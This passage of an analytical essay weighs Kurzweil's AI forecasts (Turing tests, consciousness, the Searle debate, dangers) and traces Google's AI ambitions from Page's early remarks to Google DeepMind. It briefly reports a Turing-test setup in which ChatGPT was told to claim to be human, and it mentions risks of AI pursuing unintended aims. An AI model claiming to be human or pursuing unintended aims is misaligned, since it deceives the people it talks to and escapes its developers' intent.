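The Turing tests also give some indirect evidence about emotion. Jones and Bergen found that judges asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half of the games, and that questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machine. In Finland, judges who relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and emotions, did slightly better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model handled the slang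 and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Language models can therefore often produce the emotional talk that people expect from each other. This covers most of what Kurzweil meant by being funny or expressing love convincingly, but "a deep understanding" of emotion takes more than making a good impression in conversation. A friend who understands you also remembers what upset you last month and knows when to leave you alone, and a test with strangers does not measure these abilities.

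The tests are even weaker evidence of general intelligence. In 2009 Kurzweil said the Turing test could measure whether a machine had the full flexibility of human thought. Language models have made it a poor measure, because they can answer questions on far more subjects than any person and must avoid showing this to pass. In the American experiment, the successful persona was instructed not to show wide knowledge, and judges were unusually accurate when they picked a witness as human because the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

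Direct evidence of ability is more impressive. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were less dependable when there was no clear way to check the answer, and they still made mistakes that a careful person would not. Whether Kurzweil's forecast comes true on time depends partly on the definition of human-level AI. AI could plausibly match people across most intellectual work by 2029, and may do so earlier. But in 2024 Kurzweil described AGI as a computer that can do "anything a human can do", and a system with even one persistent weakness would not meet that standard.

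### Whether the machines would be conscious

Kurzweil is more cautious about consciousness than the label "hard AI" suggests. When the Computer History Museum's interviewer asked whether and when a computer could become self-aware, he gave no date. He said that a machine could model its own thinking, and that outsiders could check this, but that it was different from having feelings. He argued that because science relies on objective observation and consciousness is subjective, nobody could build a detector that lights up green for conscious beings without relying on philosophical assumptions about what consciousness requires.

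Kurzweil's actual prediction was that future machines would seem so convincing that people would accept them as conscious, and that "they'll get mad at us if we don't believe them". He refused to dismiss the question of whether machines are conscious as meaningless, because morality and law depend on consciousness. Hurting a person is wrong because the person suffers, while breaking an object is wrong only because of its effect on the owner.

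Searle thought convincing behaviour did not prove understanding. In his best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a program for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible answers to their questions, yet the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. He has only the symbols' shapes and the rules, and Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing more.

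Kurzweil and Searle argued about this in The New York Review of Books in May 1999. Kurzweil replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that understanding could be spread across the whole program and its notes, just as Kurzweil himself understood English although none of his neurons did. He added that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine with no real understanding. Searle answered that if the man has no way to get from symbols to meanings, neither does the whole system. He pointed out that a pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person doing arithmetic but has none of the person's conscious thoughts.

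Kurzweil's reply about the whole system shows that the man's ignorance does not settle whether the system understands, but it does not show that the system does. His point about competent questioners works better for understanding than for consciousness. Two hours of hard questions can reveal whether a machine grasps how a sale changes who owns a car, but not whether it has experiences, since a machine without any could give the same answers. The machine's statements about itself in the Turing tests are especially worthless as evidence. In the Finnish experiment, for example, ChatGPT was instructed to say it was human if anyone asked.

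Kurzweil also used a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain piece by piece with electronic parts that do the same job. The personality never changes, so he concluded that the same consciousness would survive even when no biology remained. He said that most Parkinson's patients he had asked regarded their brain implants as part of themselves. But these implants replace very little of the brain's function, and in the full experiment the patients would behave the same whether or not their experience faded. His conclusion follows only if doing the same job is enough for consciousness, which Searle denied.

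Kurzweil and Searle disagreed less than their tone suggests. Searle accepted that artificial hardware could in principle cause consciousness using some chemistry other than that of neurons. He denied only that running a program was enough. He would count as a supporter of hard AI if the term is loosely defined as the view that an artificial being can be conscious. Progress in AI since 1999 has not settled whether running a program is enough, and a pass under the rules of Kurzweil's bet in 2029 would not settle it either.

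### Dangers and longer lives

Though optimistic about AI, Kurzweil warned in the Computer History Museum interview that AI at or above human level would be the most powerful technology people ever create, and could destroy us if we failed to build our moral values into it. He said the only protection against a hostile AI much more intelligent than people would be an even smarter one on our side, so it was best to avoid that situation altogether. He thought a war between humans and machines was unrealistic because the two would merge, and he worried more about groups of people using machines against each other.

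In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that AI needed more guidelines, modelled on those that biologists agreed on at Asilomar, California, to keep genetic engineering safe. He also trusted the law, because any large company whose AI caused great harm would face enormous liability. He claimed that developers put more effort into avoiding problems than into creating new systems, but offered no figures. Liability is a reasonable safeguard against ordinary accidents, but it gives much less protection against the disaster he described in 2009, because there might be no survivors to enforce it.

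Kurzweil also applies the law of accelerating returns to medicine, with less success. In 2013, according to The Week, he predicted that within 15 years medical technology would be adding a year to life expectancy every year, so people who lived until 2028 might live indefinitely. He had already said in 2009 that this was 15 years away, which meant 2024. In 2024, he estimated that progress was adding only about four months a year, and he moved the date to between 2029 and 2035.

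## Larry Page's ambitions and Levy's picture of Google as an AI company

Larry Page had been describing AI as Google's ultimate goal for about twelve years when he recruited Kurzweil in 2012. Page grew up around the subject because his father was a professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at Michigan State University. Levy heard some of Page's predictions in person and made them central to his account of the company.

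### Page's statements from 2000 to 2013

In October 2000 an interviewer asked Page what he expected to be doing in ten or twenty years. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," he replied, according to the transcript in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. He meant a search engine that understood everything on the web and knew exactly what the user wanted. It could answer almost any question, he reasoned, because almost everything is on the web. He admitted that Google was "nowhere near" this but thought it could get "incrementally closer". Fortune (2025) revisited the interview and noted that Google had only a quarter of the search market when Page gave it.

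Levy's book *In the Plex* records a similar remark from the company's early days. Page was explaining why Google's search engine did not always produce what people wanted. To produce it, he said, "you have to understand everything in the world", which computer scientists call artificial intelligence.

In 2004 Page went further in a conversation that Levy recorded and the science writer James Gleick quoted in a review of the book. Search "will be included in people's brains", Page said, so that anyone who thought about an unfamiliar subject would automatically receive information about it. Eventually, he said, an implant would supply the answer. Brin agreed but also described easier steps, such as devices that people could talk to and computers that paid attention to their surroundings. Voice assistants soon made such talking devices common, but nobody sells the implant Page described, which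 is closer to Kurzweil's singularity.

Page returned to the subject in May 2006 at Google's Zeitgeist conference in London. He said search was "probably only 5 percent of the way there" and that Google wanted an engine "that can understand anything". A user could ask it, for example, what question to put to Page. The writer Nicholas Carr discussed the speech in *Inside the Google mind*, a post on his blog Rough Type. He relied on another blogger's summary, according to which Page refused to predict when Google would succeed. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) took the same speech to mean that AI could arrive within a few years. Carr was less concerned with the date than with Page's idea of understanding, which no longer required a person to do the thinking, and he wondered whether people who relied on Google's tools would come to share that idea.

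Page made his most specific technical prediction in February 2007, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He guessed that AI would need a lot of computation and not so many clever algorithms. *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) summarises the talk, and *Google Founder* (2007), posted by James Bowery, gives a partial transcript. Page said that human DNA compresses to about 600 megabytes, less than an operating system such as Windows or Linux, and that this has to include the instructions for building a brain and starting it up. He concluded that the brain's algorithms are probably not very complicated and that the main difficulty is the amount of computation.

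Kurzweil had used the same fact about the genome to argue that scientists could work out the brain's design, while Page used it to argue for more computers. But DNA doesn't contain anything a person learns after birth, so a short program would still need a great deal of data and a method of learning from it, as well as computing power.

Matt Mahoney, replying to the transcript, gave an example of how little raw data achieves without such a method. A program could judge whether a sentence makes sense by looking for exact matches in a large body of text. Mahoney estimated that a gigabyte of text would rarely contain a match for more than about three words in a row, and that ten terabytes, ten thousand times as much, would allow about five. To handle whole sentences, a program has to generalise from the text it has processed.

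Large language models do generalise, and their success supports Page's guess. The program that trains one is far shorter than an operating system, and the training takes enormous computation. But he underrated clever algorithms. The transformer, which Google researchers invented in 2017, made this training much more effective.

By January 2013, when Levy interviewed him for WIRED, Page was impatient with gradual progress. Rosenberger writes in *Larry Page's Ambitious 10X Mindset* that Page wanted products to become ten times better and disdained companies that aimed for 10%. A product that improves by 10% a year takes about 24 years to become ten times as good, and Page thought a company improving so slowly was certain to become obsolete. Business Insider credits Levy with the label "10X". It also repeats a joke by Astro Teller, who ran Google's experimental laboratory, that Page would respond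 to a working time machine by asking why it needed to be plugged in.

This was a change of tone from 2000 and 2007, when Page said that Google was moving "incrementally closer" to AI. Hiring Kurzweil fits the later attitude better. But Page demanded tenfold improvements everywhere, and the laboratory's best-known projects were self-driving cars and computerised glasses, so the slogan is better evidence of general ambition than of a plan for AI.

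### Levy's thesis

In *In the Plex*, Levy argued that the founders had seen Google from the start as "a vehicle to realize the dream of artificial intelligence in augmenting humanity". He wrote that the company's principle was to serve its users, but that one of its goals was to build a giant learning machine that would have "uncertain consequences" for the way everyone lives.

Levy used the term AI broadly. In his 2011 talk at the Carnegie Council, he described the existing search engine as "an artificial intelligence learning machine". Google's original method, PageRank, scored a web page by the number and scores of the pages that linked to it. When Page and Brin tested it on the query "university", Michigan ranked above Stanford. Page thought this was reasonable because Michigan had more material on the web. The program relied on choices people had already made about which pages to link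 to, and had no data on teaching, research or students. It improved as the web grew because new pages brought more links.

That is learning in a loose sense, and it requires no understanding of what the pages say. Gleick called Google "the oracle of redirection" because it usually did not have the answers itself and sent people to sites that did. If PageRank counts as AI, Google was an AI company from the start, but so was any other company with a good enough ranking formula. The thesis is more interesting, but harder to prove, if it means that Google was working towards the machine Page described in 2000.

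Levy told Swift (2011), in *An inside look at the Googleplex*, that it was misleading to call Google a media company, and described it as an AI, internet and technology company. In a February 2012 online discussion, *Steven Levy, In the (Google)Plex* (Lebkowsky and Levy, 2012), he said Google believed its future lay in better, deeper and more personalised search. Most of its money still came from the advertisements beside the results.

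The harmful consequences Levy described to the Carnegie Council concerned privacy. Google's social network Buzz automatically connected users with the people they emailed. Employees tested it and liked it, because nobody at Google minded colleagues knowing whom they wrote to. After the launch, some users complained that former boyfriends could now see their contacts. Page told Levy that nobody could predict which products would cause this kind of trouble. Buzz was trivial compared with a machine that understands everything, but a company building such a machine could make the same mistake, because its staff are a poor sample of the people its products affect.

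Levy's tone was a little darker in 2013. Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil and the Brains Behind the Google Brain* (2013) quotes his comment in WIRED on Google's attempt to build an artificial brain, which "some may consider thrilling and others deeply unsettling. Or both." He did not say which reaction he had. The name Google Brain, which belonged to a research project on neural networks, probably encouraged both. The project's best-known achievement was still a system that had learned to detect cats.

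### Better search, AI and AGI

A company's ambitions for AI can range from improving its search results, to building systems with broader abilities such as recognising speech or describing pictures, to building AGI. Page's ideal search engine falls somewhere between the last two. It would have to understand any question, but he described it as giving answers, not doing a person's job.

Google's plans for 2006 were mostly about search. eWeek reported on leaked documents that listed creating the world's top AI laboratory among the company's biggest goals, along with removing spam in the top 20 languages. Mehta (2006), in *Google's Plans leaked*, reproduces an account in which Google wanted the laboratory in order to be the best in search.

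Goertzel looked for something more ambitious when he gave a talk at Google in May 2007 but did not find it. Peter Norvig, the director of research, introduced him with a joke, which Goertzel reconstructed from memory. In it, Page asked whether Google should be doing something about "Strong AI", so Norvig opened the project-planning software and entered human-level intelligence for 2030 (a year after Kurzweil's serious prediction). Within an hour someone had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

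Goertzel concluded that Google was making no serious effort at AGI. The company hired excellent programmers and gave them huge amounts of data, but he thought AGI was a conceptual problem about how minds work. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would "buy it rather than build it". He had visited only once, and he was not a neutral witness because he ran a small AGI company, but he said he had tried to find evidence against his view.

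Three months earlier, Page had told the scientists' meeting that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence". Goertzel may not have met them, and Page also said that very few people were working on it. The strongest evidence against Levy's thesis is Fast Company's 2019 report that hardly anyone at Google was seriously working on AI before 2012. That cannot be right if AI includes machine learning for existing products, because Page said in 2006 that many of Google's systems already used learning techniques. But if AI means research on machines with broader abilities, the report matches what Goertzel saw. Levy was right about the founders' hopes, but few of their employees were working towards them until about 2012.

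The Google Brain project began in 2011 and used the company's data and its vast network of computers to train large neural networks. Levy wrote, when introducing his January 2015 article *Google Search Will Be Your Next Brain*, that Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, built the system. According to the Academy of Achievement's profile, parts of the technology went into speech recognition on Android phones. Google Brain is good evidence that the company was building AI for purposes beyond search, but it doesn't show that the project was aimed at AGI.

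In March 2013, the month before Levy's interview with Kurzweil appeared, Google bought a three-person start-up from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* gives the price as $44 million, or almost $15 million a person, so Google was plainly paying for expertise. Hinton had spent three decades as a professor in what the magazine calls "an unglamorous subfield", and the purchase is strong evidence that Google now took deep learning seriously, though we can infer little from it about what the company hoped deep learning would eventually achieve.

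The best evidence that Google wanted AGI is its purchase in January 2014 of DeepMind, a London company whose founders had set out to build it. Levy gives the price as $400 million, while *Are the robots about to rise?* (2014), the Guardian's interview with Kurzweil, gives £242 million, about the same amount at the time. One investor in DeepMind had called the effort "a Manhattan project of AI" and said that if anybody could achieve AI, this team would. Investors have good reason to praise a company they have just sold, but DeepMind had never hidden its aim, and Google knew about it when it bought the company.

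DeepMind's price also indicates how much AGI mattered to Google at the time. According to the Academy of Achievement, Google had paid $3.1 billion for the advertising company DoubleClick and $12.5 billion for the phone maker Motorola Mobility. DeepMind cost about an eighth as much as DoubleClick and 3% as much as Motorola. In the same period Google was also buying robotics companies, including Meka Robotics and Schaft. AGI was a serious bet for Google in 2014, but it was one of many that the company funded with advertising revenue.

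Levy later wrote about Google's attempts to bring machine learning into every part of the company, in an article that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommended. Google still needed to do this, which is another reason to doubt that AI had been at the centre of its work all along.

Goertzel correctly predicted that Google would buy its way into AGI research, but the language models that later brought AGI closer came largely from skilled programming and masses of data, the combination he had dismissed.

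### Google DeepMind

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, took charge of the combined group, which develops Google's Gemini language models. The Decoder's *Google aims to deliver "world's most advanced AI" in 2024* reports on another leaked list of company goals, the first of which was to deliver "the world's most advanced, safe, and responsible AI". Google had wanted an AI laboratory for search in 2006, but by 2024 AI was the main goal in its own right. Levy's description of Google fits the company of the 2020s much better than the one he observed for his book.

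Google's search engine now often uses Gemini to write an answer instead of only listing pages. This is close to what Page described in 2000, although some of the answers are wrong.

Google DeepMind says openly that it wants to build AGI. In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, its researchers considered it plausible that by 2030 an AI system would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They focused on the risks that people would use such a system to do harm and that the system would pursue aims its developers did not intend.

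Google DeepMind's main safety commitment is its Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google DeepMind tests its models for these abilities and plans tighter security and limits on use for any model that reaches a threshold. The framework is much more specific than a promise to be responsible, but Google sets the thresholds and can rewrite them. From 2018, Google's published AI principles included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but the company removed it in February 2025.

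Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet, Google's parent company, at the end of 2019. Brin came back to work on Gemini after ChatGPT appeared, and at Google's developer conference in May 2025 he said the company intended Gemini to be the first AGI. Page, who had talked about AI earlier and more often, has taken no comparable public role. Both men remained on Alphabet's board, and their shares let them control the company and choose the directors who oversee its AI work.
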